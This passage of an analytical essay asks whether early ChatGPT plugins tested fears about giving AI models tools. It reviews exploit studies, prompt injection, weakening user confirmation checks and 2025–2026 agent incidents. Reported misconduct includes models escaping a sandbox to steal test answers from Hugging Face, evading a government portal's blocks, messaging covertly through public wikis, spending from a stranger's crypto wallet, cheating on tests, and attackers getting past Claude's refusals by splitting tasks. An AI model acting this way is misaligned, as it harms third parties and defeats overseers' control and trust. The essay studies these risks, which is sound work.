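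He was speaking three years later, and the details don't quite fit GPT-4, whose standard context window held about 8,000 tokens. They fit better if he was thinking of the first weeks, when plugins probably ran on GPT-3.5. He was also promoting OpenAI's newer agents, which look better if their predecessor failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI cofounder envisions "almost no interface" future* noted that OpenAI had nonetheless marketed plugins confidently.

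Still, it is an unflattering remark for a company's president to make about its own product, and it is consistent with the tests and the low use of plugins.

But Brockman was talking about whether plugins were useful. A tool that is too unreliable for its owner can still be good enough for a thief, who may need it to work only once.

### What GPT-4 could do

The best evidence against the view that GPT-4 was too weak to test the worry comes from computer security. Before the launch, OpenAI's hired testers had found GPT-4 poor at building attacks on software flaws. A year later, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, gave it a web browser, web search and a terminal, and had it attack 15 publicly known flaws. They reproduced the flawed software in a sandbox, so the attacks affected nobody.

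When the agent received the official description of a flaw, it succeeded on 40% of its attempts, and it exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five tries. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none. The agent's program was only 91 lines long, and the researchers put the cost at $8.80 per successful attack, compared with an estimated $25 for a human expert.

The attacks also took more steps than the capability reply would suggest. The agent averaged about 24 actions per attempt. If any mistake had made an attempt fail, a 40% success rate over 24 actions would require the agent to get each action right 96% of the time. At that rate, a 100-step attack would work about once in 50 tries. One successful attack did take 100 steps, although 70 of them were just navigating a website. The agent was probably recovering from some of its mistakes, which GPT-4 couldn't do if the second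 premise were true.

An earlier paper from the same group, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), reported similar results on specially built websites. Without being told which flaw to look for, a GPT-4 agent exploited 11 of 15 flaws within five tries and succeeded on 43% of attempts.

Chris Rohlf, a security specialist, thought both papers claimed too much. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found that working attacks on 11 of the 15 public flaws were already online, most of them simple and often in the first search result. The agent could search the web, so it may have copied attacks rather than devised them. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw but no web access, it failed. The researchers had withheld their prompts and code for ethical reasons, so nobody outside the group could check.

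In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, a review of the earlier paper, Rohlf (2024) complained that the researchers had not compared their agent with ordinary hacking software, which had found and exploited such flaws for years. The researchers had also tried the agent on about 50 real websites they thought likely to be vulnerable, and it found one flaw, which was harmless. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), which compares studies of this kind, adds that the group gave its agents background documents on hacking. In a later study by the group, success fell to about a quarter without such documents.

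Without a description of the flaw, the agent exploited only one of the 15, though it correctly identified five. Results were also lower on CVE-Bench, a test released in March 2025 that covers a broader set of flaws, all of them severe and in web applications. The first results that *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists for it range from 7% to 12.5%, even though some of those agents also had descriptions. By February 2026, an OpenAI model had reached 90% on most of the same tasks. The 87% that made headlines was probably due in good part to the choice of flaws.

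Rohlf's criticism is persuasive about what the agent understood, but less so about what it could do. A program that finds a published attack and makes it work would still be useful to a criminal who can't do that alone. But this agent had a terminal and ran through the API, while ChatGPT's code interpreter had no internet connection. If the agent added risk, it did so by the route Mowshowitz had pointed to, not through plugins.

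Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4's knowledge cutoff as 6 November 2023, so they were probably using the November version. In January, METR estimated that this version was almost level with the March one, so the difference in version is less of a problem than it might seem. GPT-4 as people had it in 2023 could therefore do some tasks that take many steps, provided somebody had already worked out what needed doing.

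### Harm that needs little autonomy

A thief doesn't need a model that can run a long campaign. Rehberger's email attack took ChatGPT only three steps, which the attacker had planned beforehand.

Fraud is similar. In OpenAI's pre-launch tests, GPT-4 was bad at finding targets but good at drafting convincing phishing emails once it had some background on the victim. The agent that researched the wrong student relied on GPT-4 for the whole job. A human fraudster would have noticed the mistake immediately and could have used GPT-4 only for the writing.

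Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety had warned about leaked data and misused accounts. GPT-4 was strong enough to test those warnings, so they can't defend them by saying the model was too weak. A better defence is that few people used the riskiest plugins and that victims of covert theft might never have found out.

GPT-4 failed every serious test of its ability to plan and persist without human help, so a critic can still argue that it was too weak to test the worry about disasters that depend on that ability, such as the spread of copies that nobody controls.

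### What the reply concedes

Critics who reply that GPT-4 was too weak to do serious harm by itself can't also maintain that the world narrowly escaped a rogue GPT-4. If it was that weak, then connecting it to tools added little risk of that kind, which is the low-added-risk view of 2023. The WebGPT paper had based its own judgement of the risk on GPT-3's weakness, so the capability reply applies the same argument to the next model.

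The critic can still say that OpenAI was careless. Its evidence in March 2023 was a preliminary test of a different version of the model, which OpenAI itself said was not enough for a reliable judgement. OpenAI guessed correctly that the model was too weak, but the measurements that support this came after it had opened the plugins to users.

The argument that the launch was justified because GPT-4 was weak also loses force with every new model. Kinniment and colleagues warned in 2023 that their results gave no good assurance about the next generation, such as a model with 100 times the effective computing power, unless somebody tested it during training. Anyone who wants to connect a model with a 16-hour horizon to the web needs a better reason than GPT-4's year, such as Christiano's claim that cleverness is dangerous with or without the web.

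### What would count as a test?

Someone who argues that GPT-4 was too weak to test the worry can say the same of GPT-5, or any later model, that causes no disaster. Used this way, the argument is compatible with any number of years without a disaster, so it is no longer an empirical claim.

We can avoid this problem by saying beforehand what a model would have to be able to do for its record to count. ARA is the clearest such threshold from 2023. Researchers described it before any model was close, listed the abilities it required and published tasks that a model at that level should mostly be able to do. OpenAI used similar tasks the following year. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, completed some of the steps but scored 0% over 100 trials. Because the threshold was set before this test, it is fair to say that GPT-4o was also below it.

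However, a test needs more than the ARA threshold. Kinniment and colleagues expected the risks to be much harder to limit once a system could replicate and adapt by itself, but they did not say how much harm to expect, or how soon. A quiet year with a model above the threshold would therefore not clearly refute them.

A full test would need a forecast that specified the ability, the kind of access, the period and the amount of harm. A critic might have said in 2023, "Once a model can do half of all week-long software tasks and a million people have connected one to their email, I expect an accident or attack costing at least $100 million within a year." If that year passed quietly, the critic would have been wrong, or at least overconfident. No critic seems to have made such a forecast. Even Habryka and the LessWrong writer who saw "no way back", who had both said in advance that the danger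 would come from later models, did not say which abilities would show that it had arrived.

This is harder because METR's tasks became too short to measure the best models precisely just as those models reached time horizons of many hours. METR's November report is aptly titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

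Even so, it is no longer plausible to say that the leading models can't carry out a plan with many steps. Critics who still want to use the capability reply would have to point to another weakness, and poor judgement is one candidate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Poor judgement of that sort might well keep a model from carrying out a complicated crime. But a critic who thinks so should say now how good a model's judgement would have to be, because there will probably always be something that the latest model does badly.

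## Did the launches make tool access normal before stronger models arrived?

Critics can also accept that GPT-4 with plugins did little damage that year, but argue that the main harm was the precedent the launches set. On this view, a leading company had connected its model to people's email accounts and nothing terrible had followed, so companies then routinely connected much stronger models.

The reply contains three claims:

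- Companies gave later models wider access than ChatGPT had in 2023.
- The 2023 launches helped to cause this.
- The result is more dangerous than what would have happened otherwise.

It is fairly easy to show that access widened, but that alone doesn't mean the launches were to blame. Companies might have done the same without plugins. Starting early may also have made later systems safer, in which case the launches would deserve some credit.

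### What became of the 2023 safeguards

OpenAI's main safeguards in 2023 were a browser that could not submit forms, a code sandbox with no internet connection, and advice to plugin developers to ask users before changing anything.

The limit on forms was the first to go, in October 2024, when Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets its model Claude look at screenshots, move a cursor, click and type. In principle, a model that can do this can fill in any form a person can, but in practice Claude was bad at using a computer. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, it scored 14.9% on a test of ordinary computer tasks, where people usually score 70 to 75%. It also wandered off task while Anthropic was recording a coding demonstration, and started looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

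Computer use was also awkward to set up because developers had to run the software on their own machines. OpenAI removed that obstacle in January 2025 with Operator. Willison explained that OpenAI ran the browser in the cloud and customers used it through a website. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, brought the same abilities into ChatGPT that July.

OpenAI's current version is ChatGPT Work, released on 9 July 2026. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) found that its browser could click, type, move files and stay logged in to websites between tasks. The user enters passwords directly, so the model never sees them. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reported that, by default, ChatGPT Work asks before it uses a website, but users can change that setting. This check covers a whole website, whereas OpenAI's 2023 documentation called for confirmation before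 each request that might change something.

The code sandbox has gone without direct internet access for much longer. In 2023, users could partly get around this by uploading extra software for ChatGPT to install, as Willison showed in *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua*. Nearly three years later, in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) found that ChatGPT could fetch such software itself through an intermediary server, though its code still could not contact the internet directly. A new tool could download files, but only from addresses ChatGPT had already viewed in the conversation. When Willison added extra information to an address, a method that could be used to steal data, the tool returned an error.

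In August 2026, ordinary ChatGPT conversations still had an offline sandbox. A user complained in the forum thread *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests* that the model kept trying to look things up online from inside it. But Simon Willison found that code in ChatGPT Work could reach the open internet, apparently with no limit on which sites, according to The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026). Claude's equivalent could reach only a short list of approved sites.

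OpenAI therefore kept the 2023 restriction and built a second product without one. Shlok reports that the company plans to merge the two products by the end of 2026, and it isn't clear whether the merged product will have the restriction.

### The user's click

The practice of asking users to confirm actions has changed most in programming tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user before running most commands. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an alternative called auto mode, in which a separate program, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OECD's *Anthropic Introduces Claude Code 'Auto Mode' with Safety Guardrails* (2026) classed auto mode as a safety improvement.

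Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August. In October Anthropic said it would extend this to most of its Claude apps.

This sounds like the outcome Dan Hendrycks feared in 2023, with humans "out of the loop", though human review had already been a weak check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

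The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that a human had approved and missed only six that a human caught. If Anthropic had used both checks, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer auto mode, since it says some business customers produce about 25% more code changes with it. Still, 62% of real users had at some point turned the checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Willison (2026), who worries a great deal about prompt injection, was convinced that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that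 it would still let through 11% of those dangerous commands.

OpenAI's 2023 advice about confirmation therefore probably gave less protection than it seemed to. A plugin user booking a flight had even less reason than a paid tester to read the request carefully.

Some changes have restricted tool access. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the network requests an attacker could use to get data out of ChatGPT. In July, Willison reported that Anthropic had stopped one of Claude's web tools from following links it found on fetched pages, after a researcher used such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. But these restrictions are exceptions. Shlok cites a report that ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had passed 10 million users within three weeks of the July launch. That is perhaps five times as many people as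 could have used plugins in July 2023. The critics are right that access widened, and more people now have that access with stronger models.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier about a week after OpenAI launched plugins. That timing is the best evidence that the launch influenced another company, and the Center for AI Safety thought OpenAI's decision had likely put pressure on Anthropic.

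The nonprofit may be right, but a week is a short time to notice a competitor's launch, decide to copy it and build the copy. Anthropic might already have been planning the connection. Zapier had just built one for ChatGPT and had an obvious interest in offering it to other models. The nonprofit gave no evidence from inside either company and called its explanation only likely.

Plugins also arrived in the middle of a series of similar projects:

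| Date | System | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | BlenderBot 2, from Facebook | A chatbot that wrote search queries and used the results |
| December 2021 | WebGPT, from OpenAI | A model that could keep searching and follow links |
| October 2022 | LangChain, an open-source project | Ready-made code for connecting models to tools |
| February 2023 | Toolformer, from Meta | A model that had learned when to call a tool |
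| February 2023 | Bing's chatbot, from Microsoft | An early GPT-4 with web search, for the public |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | A chatbot that could act through other companies' services |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | A model that could click and type in ordinary software |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | The same kind of ability as a hosted product |

At the time, The Decoder compared plugins to Toolformer, and Digital Trends compared ChatGPT's browser to Bing's chatbot. In its announcement, OpenAI named WebGPT and BlenderBot 2 among the work that had motivated browsing, and said that many developers were trying similar ideas.

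OpenAI had also just released a working paper estimating how many jobs language models might affect. According to the Center for AI Safety, the estimated share of potentially exposed jobs rose from 14% to 46% when the models were given tools. Any company that believed an estimate like this had a strong financial reason to add tools, whatever OpenAI did with plugins.

Plugins were probably not the model for what came later, because they flopped. Anthropic took the most important later step, letting a model fill in forms on any website. OpenAI followed three months later with a product that, as Willison noted, looked like Anthropic's demonstration. The plugin format did not last either. OpenAI had hoped in 2023 that it would lead to an open standard, but most of the connections in ChatGPT Work now use the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024.

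The causal claim is more convincing about OpenAI itself. Shlok traces the company's attempts to connect ChatGPT to other services, starting with plugins and continuing with GPTs in November 2023, "connectors" in June 2025 and "apps" late that year. In 2026 OpenAI went back to calling them plugins, and the new directory holds more than 1,000, about as many as the old store when it closed. This line of work also began before 2023. OpenAI listed Jacob Hilton, who had led the earlier WebGPT project, among the contributors to the plugin launch.

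Anthropic did not cite the quiet record of earlier tool access when it released computer use, and OpenAI does not seem to have cited it for Operator or ChatGPT Work. One might expect companies to mention that record if it had made them bolder about widening access. For computer use, Anthropic said that it had assessed the updated model under its own safety policy and found that the model did not need stricter safeguards than it already had. For auto mode, it cited its experiment, attacks by outside testers and an analysis of real sessions. These are measurements of the product itself, which are much better evidence than the lack of disasters with the previous product.

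This evidence doesn't rule out that the launches had an influence. Companies rarely write in a product announcement that they have got used to something, and if there had been a disaster in 2023, managers would surely have been more hesitant in 2025. But a disaster would have been unusual. Chatbots that act for their users probably arrived some months earlier because of plugins, but the models of 2026 would very likely be online even if plugins had never launched.

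### The 2022 argument about norms

Habryka, Hilton and Christiano had argued about precedents before ChatGPT existed. Habryka feared that others would copy WebGPT, and named Adept, a startup that seemed to be doing something similar.

He was particularly worried about training models by having them act on the live internet. This rewards a model for pursuing goals through long sequences of actions, many of which have permanent effects that are hard to supervise. He also pointed out that many plans for controlling advanced AI involved limiting what a system could remember between sessions. A system with direct internet access could store information elsewhere, which would make the limit nearly impossible to enforce.

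One reply was that OpenAI was arguably following a trend, since Facebook had given a language model access to a search engine about half a year before WebGPT. But WebGPT went further in the direction Habryka disliked, because it could also click links, whereas Facebook's system only wrote a query and received some documents.

Hilton thought early work would set good precedents as well as reveal risks while the stakes were low. He wanted researchers to assess the risk of unintended behaviour carefully before each project and to monitor the model during it. Habryka partly agreed. He favoured finding dangerous behaviour as early as possible, provided the researchers used strong safeguards and made it very clear that such work would soon have to stop. He did not think the WebGPT researchers had made that clear.

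Christiano doubted that the norm was worth protecting. He thought keeping AI off the internet would mainly change how capable a system had to be before people considered it dangerous. He argued that developers should build an AI that would not stab them if it were holding a knife and they turned their backs, or not build one at all. Making sure that all the knives were plastic was "a pretty lame norm" and might make it harder to see which systems could not be trusted. He accepted that letting small failures happen can get people into bad habits, but thought this argument was wrong more often than right. He also thought that a world where powerful AI systems existed but nobody used their capabilities would not last long and was not especially desirable.

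Habryka was right that others would do the same, though it is doubtful that WebGPT had much to do with it. In hindsight, his strongest point was his condition about stopping, because neither OpenAI in 2023 nor Anthropic in 2024 named a level of capability at which it would withdraw tool access. Without a stopping point, a routine model upgrade alone can turn a low-stakes experiment into a high-stakes one.

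At least one form of boxing continued after the argument. Anthropic did not let Claude access the internet during its computer-use training, citing safety reasons. It trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. This avoided the kind of training Habryka had objected to, although customers could then connect the model to whatever they liked.

### The case for starting early

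In 2024 Anthropic made much the same case as Hilton. It argued that computer use mainly made it easier for a model to apply skills it already had, but might worsen any catastrophic risks that future models might pose. Anthropic judged it "likely better" to introduce the feature while its models were still fairly safe, and deal with the problems then, than to first add it to a much more dangerous model.

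This depends on what would have happened without the early launches. Let *p* be the probability that companies would give tools to dangerous models even if nobody had released tools early. Suppose that they are certain to do so after an early release, but that its lessons prevent a share *r* of the harm. If H is the harm that would follow without those lessons, the expected harm is *p* × H without an early release and (1 − *r*) × H with one. Ignoring the small harms of the early release itself, starting early is better if *r* is greater than 1 − *p*.

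If companies were 95% likely to connect dangerous models to tools anyway, the lessons from an early release need to prevent only a little over 5% of the harm for the release to be worthwhile. If the chance was 50%, because a norm against tool access might have held, they need to prevent more than half. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the critic's claims depend on each other, because the lessons need to prevent less harm if tool access was more likely anyway. The evidence from 2021 to 2023 suggests that the chance was high.

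It is less clear how much people learned from the early releases. The download tool that Willison tested in January 2026 blocks the trick that Rehberger had used to extract an email summary. Defences against hidden instructions have also improved. In an outside test commissioned by Anthropic, its newest models, with auto mode on, resisted all 720 attacks. The testers used only 72 different scenarios, ten times each, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the attack success rate of about 0.4% if all the attempts were independent and about 4% if only the scenarios were. Even with that uncertainty, the result is a much better answer to the problem of hidden instructions than OpenAI gave in 2023.

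But companies could have learned these things without millions of customers. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated prompt injection with mock-ups. OpenAI could have paid 1,000 people to click on confirmation requests before the plugin launch, and would probably have found that they approved nearly everything. Moreover, an early release reduces later risk only if the company acts on what it learns, and OpenAI dismissed one of Rehberger's reports.

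The realistic alternative in 2023 was probably the same tools with stricter rules. OpenAI could have kept third-party plugins read-only until it had published attack rates, or enforced confirmation itself instead of leaving it to developers. The actual launch looks worse compared with that alternative than with a total ban, which competitors would have ignored. Stricter rules would have delayed some shopping and email plugins that few people used, and set the precedent that a company publishes attack rates before it connects a model to people's accounts. By August 2026 Anthropic was publishing figures of this kind. OpenAI had still not explained how it protected ChatGPT Work against prompt injection, according to The AI Wire's account of Willison's test.

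### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 with a fault its engineers knew about. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. They had worn away on earlier flights, but the shuttle had returned safely each time. Engineers warned that cold weather would make the problem worse. The U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* recounts that schedule pressure and the run of apparently successful launches outweighed their concerns. Challenger broke apart soon after launch, and all seven people on board died.

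Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* quotes a definition in which people in an organisation become so used to deviant behaviour that they no longer see it as deviant, even though they "far exceed their own rules for the elementary safety". After each warning, NASA acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. But it used its previous decision as the standard for each review. Over nine years, the joint movement NASA would accept went from a cautious level to a very risky one, and the organisation did not realise how far its standard had moved.

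Rehberger applied this idea to AI in a December 2025 essay. In Willison's (2025) summary, organisations that relax their safety standards without consequences start to build the unsafe attitude into their culture, which works until something goes wrong. Willison had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection while it had caused no losses that made headlines.

The history of confirmation fits the comparison rather well. In 2023, OpenAI's documentation assumed that users would read each request before deciding whether to approve it. By 2026 users were approving nearly all requests, and Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Auto mode did very well by that standard, but its check missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands, which looks much less impressive when compared with the attentive user OpenAI had assumed.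 Both comparisons are fair, but the default was based only on the easier one, with the average user.

But the comparison fails in other ways. NASA had a rule to deviate from, whereas no AI company had promised to keep its models offline. After WebGPT, one LessWrong reader complained that hardly anyone was pressing the companies to contain their models. Someone else replied that people agreed boxing could not hold an advanced AI for long but disagreed about whether it was worth doing to gain a few months or years. OpenAI could not get used to breaking a norm that existed mainly in forum discussions. The closest thing to a company rule was the WebGPT researchers' principle about the burden of proof, which was too vague for anyone to be caught breaking it.

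NASA also kept flying much the same O-ring joint and took reassurance from those flights. AI companies replace their models every few months, so past success is weaker evidence about the current one, but they can also fix problems. Anthropic had people try to break auto mode and improved it when they succeeded. In one such exercise, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. However, AI companies also face attackers who look for new ways to make their systems fail, a problem NASA did not have with the O-rings.

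The comparison with Challenger is also persuasive partly because people know the shuttle exploded. Organisations regularly relax rules, often because the rules were too strict, and few people write about the cases that turn out well. Saying in advance that AI companies are repeating Challenger assumes that a disaster is coming. Willison did give a date, predicting "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026. In August, after reading Anthropic's results, he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

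## What happened when stronger models had tools?

By early December 2026, no AI agent was known to have caused a disaster on the scale of Challenger. But agents running on stronger models had done more damage than ChatGPT's plugins are known to have done. In 2025, the worst cases involved people using Anthropic's Claude to attack others. In 2026, the best-known cases involved OpenAI's own agents, which got into other organisations' systems without anyone asking them to.

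| Date | Model | Access | Known harm | Did a person direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported August 2025 | Claude | Running commands, with internet access | Data theft from at least 17 organisations, with ransom demands | Yes |
| Reported November 2025 | Claude | The same, plus hacking tools | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets | Yes, at a few points |
| 18 June 2026 | An OpenAI agent | The web, for a research task | Entry to non-public parts of an Australian government portal | No |
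| 9–13 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model | A test environment meant to be isolated | Break-in at Hugging Face and theft of test answers | No |
| Several weeks in 2026 | OpenAI agents | Supposedly controlled web access | Thousands of messages on public wikis | No |

### Attacks that people ordered

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal personal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude did much of the technical work of breaking in. It also helped choose which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom amounts, and wrote the ransom notes. Stealing that much personal data was a serious harm even if no victim paid.

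Claude Code's work for the extortionist required tools, unlike nearly everything the hacking groups of early 2024 got from OpenAI's models.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The group got round Claude's refusals by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so somebody had to check its results.

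Both accounts depend mainly on Anthropic, which had the logs. Anthropic sells AI to defenders, so it has some interest in describing impressive attacks, but it has an equally obvious interest in not publicizing criminal use of its product.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse requests to attack software because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, only a narrow connection for installing software. The models got out of this environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test,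 and took the answers from its database.

The agent took about 17,600 actions at Hugging Face, most of which failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A failed action set the agent back very little, and it could try something else. If any mistake ruined the plan, as in the simple formula for long plans, an attack like this would have been hopeless. Critics had said that GPT-4 couldn't recover from mistakes this way.

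The known damage was small. Every destructive command the agent sent to Hugging Face's cloud systems was in a form that only simulated the result. Hugging Face still had to investigate and clean up, and the models also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended.

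The Australian case took longer to become public. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page describes an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines. A Medicare statistics portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but it got past the blocks and entered areas that were not public. The database dates the breach to 18 June. The Associated Press first gave the date as 18 July, in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), but its later story, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), also puts the breach in June.

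The government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. He was bothered that nobody had asked the agent to break in. OpenAI told the government about the break-in on 10 September, 12 weeks after the June date, by emailing a department's generic address. Australia's security agencies had not noticed anything before then.

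Another group of OpenAI agents used public wikis as message boards. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that they spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages to help each other with a web research benchmark. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters had reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

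This closely resembles the Wikipedia example in the 2021 WebGPT paper. Five years later, the models were much stronger and the restrictions evidently failed.

In September, Fortune (2026) reported traces of the agents on more websites. They had requested a single news page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times, leaving one user's access key in a log that anyone could read. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one agent that got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. Another found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it. In its written reasoning, this agent considered whether it had permission, then treated the money as "effectively abandoned".

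The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers, like OpenAI, disclosed models that had tried to cheat on tests of their hacking ability.

### How much ordinary use was there?

These cases should be weighed against a very large amount of uneventful use, which nobody seems to have measured properly. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that a monitoring system had reviewed tens of millions of interactions with OpenAI's internal coding agents.

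If the roughly 10 million users of ChatGPT Work and Codex each gave an agent one task a day, agents would do about 300 million tasks a month. If none led to serious harm, the rule of three would put the rate of such harm below one in 100 million tasks, assuming the tasks were independent. The number of tasks is invented, but agents plainly do a great deal of work without causing damage that people notice.

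METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something or avoid detection. The list can't be used to calculate a rate, because METR was collecting examples and had no count of the times agents behaved. It excludes the extortion and espionage campaigns because Claude was doing roughly what its users wanted.

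The worst cases came from criminals, spies and OpenAI's own research rather than ordinary users. The formula that calculated expected harm by multiplying the number of users by an average risk therefore works badly here. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet may face almost no danger, while a single extortionist with the same product can harm 17 organisations. Another million careful users would lower the average risk without protecting any of the victims.

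The late discoveries also make the quiet record of 2023 weaker evidence of low risk. OpenAI did not learn of three of the four incidents it added in October until August or September, though all had happened in June. It had the agents' written reasoning and could search it. A plugin user whose email leaked in 2023 had only a chat window that looked normal. If anything, these cases make it look less likely that anyone would have traced covert theft to a plugin.

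### Do the cases support the capability reply?

GPT-4's quiet year was a poor guide to what stronger models would do with tools. GPT-4 on its own had failed to phish one consenting student. Two years later, Claude helped one person extort 17 organisations, and in 2026 OpenAI's models broke into a company without being told to. Over the same period, METR's estimates of models' time horizons, which measure the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take people, rose from a few minutes to many hours.

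Some of the increase may have other causes. By 2026 there were many more agents, they had wider access, and more people were looking for misbehaviour. OpenAI set up its disclosures page only after the Hugging Face attack, so a count of published cases would exaggerate the growth. But more careful counting can't explain why the kind of harm changed from leaked summaries in a researcher's own test account to break-ins at real organisations.

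Thomas Ptacek, a security expert, doubted that only a leading model could have attacked Hugging Face. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he said that an open-weights model from 2025, which anybody can download, could do the same in most networks with the right software built around it. He thought the attack was surprising only because people had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. If he is right, models had the necessary ability before the attack made headlines. GPT-4's quiet year would still be a poor test of the risk from tool access, because the open models of 2025 were also far better than GPT-4 at this kind of work.

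Ability was probably not the only difference. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that models could carry out complex attacks, particularly when developers had removed their safeguards. Training may also have taught the models to cheat. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher whom Forlini quotes, said there was reason to believe that OpenAI's agents had been rewarded for cheating that an automated grader missed. ExploitGym may have made cheating more likely because it accepted only the intended solution to each problem. A critic of its design pointed out that a model that found two solutions had to guess which one counted or find the answer key.

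Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrustworthy AI, warned against claiming too much from the attack. He suspected that OpenAI had not yet trained some of the models to behave well, in which case the attack would not show that such training fails. OpenAI had not said whether it had trained them this way. His caution applies to tool access too, because a research model with its refusals turned down is a bad stand-in for the version that subscribers get, just as ARC's early GPT-4 was for the one connected to plugins.

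### Where did the access come from?

The precedent reply fits the extortion and espionage cases best. Anthropic sold a strong model that could run commands, and the attackers bought it as other customers did. If AI companies had never got used to selling such products, both attackers would have had to look elsewhere. But the connection to ChatGPT's plugins is weak. Claude Code is a tool for programmers, closer to what developers had been building through the API than to the plugins. A capable spy agency could have built its own agent through the API too, so Mowshowitz's point about developers in 2023 still applied.

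OpenAI's wiki agents, by contrast, were working on a benchmark, and its hospital and cryptocurrency cases also arose in training or testing. OpenAI did not need a consumer product to give a research model web access, and had already done so with WebGPT in 2021. So these cases are better evidence for Oliver Habryka's warning about training models on the live internet than for any complaint about plugins.

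The Hugging Face case may belong here as well. OpenAI called it an evaluation, but in a later talk described a training run that began on 7 May. This led Willison to suspect that the models were still learning from rewards and had not yet been trained to hold back, though he said he knew little about how such training works in practice.

The precedent of connecting models to the internet does not explain the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had meant to keep those models offline while it tested how dangerous they were. Beth Barnes of METR argued that OpenAI deserved credit for running such tests with refusals reduced, because a company that skipped them could simply report that it had found no worrying abilities. That seems right, though the value of these tests is also a reason to build much stronger containment before the next one.

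### Would withholding tools have prevented the harm?

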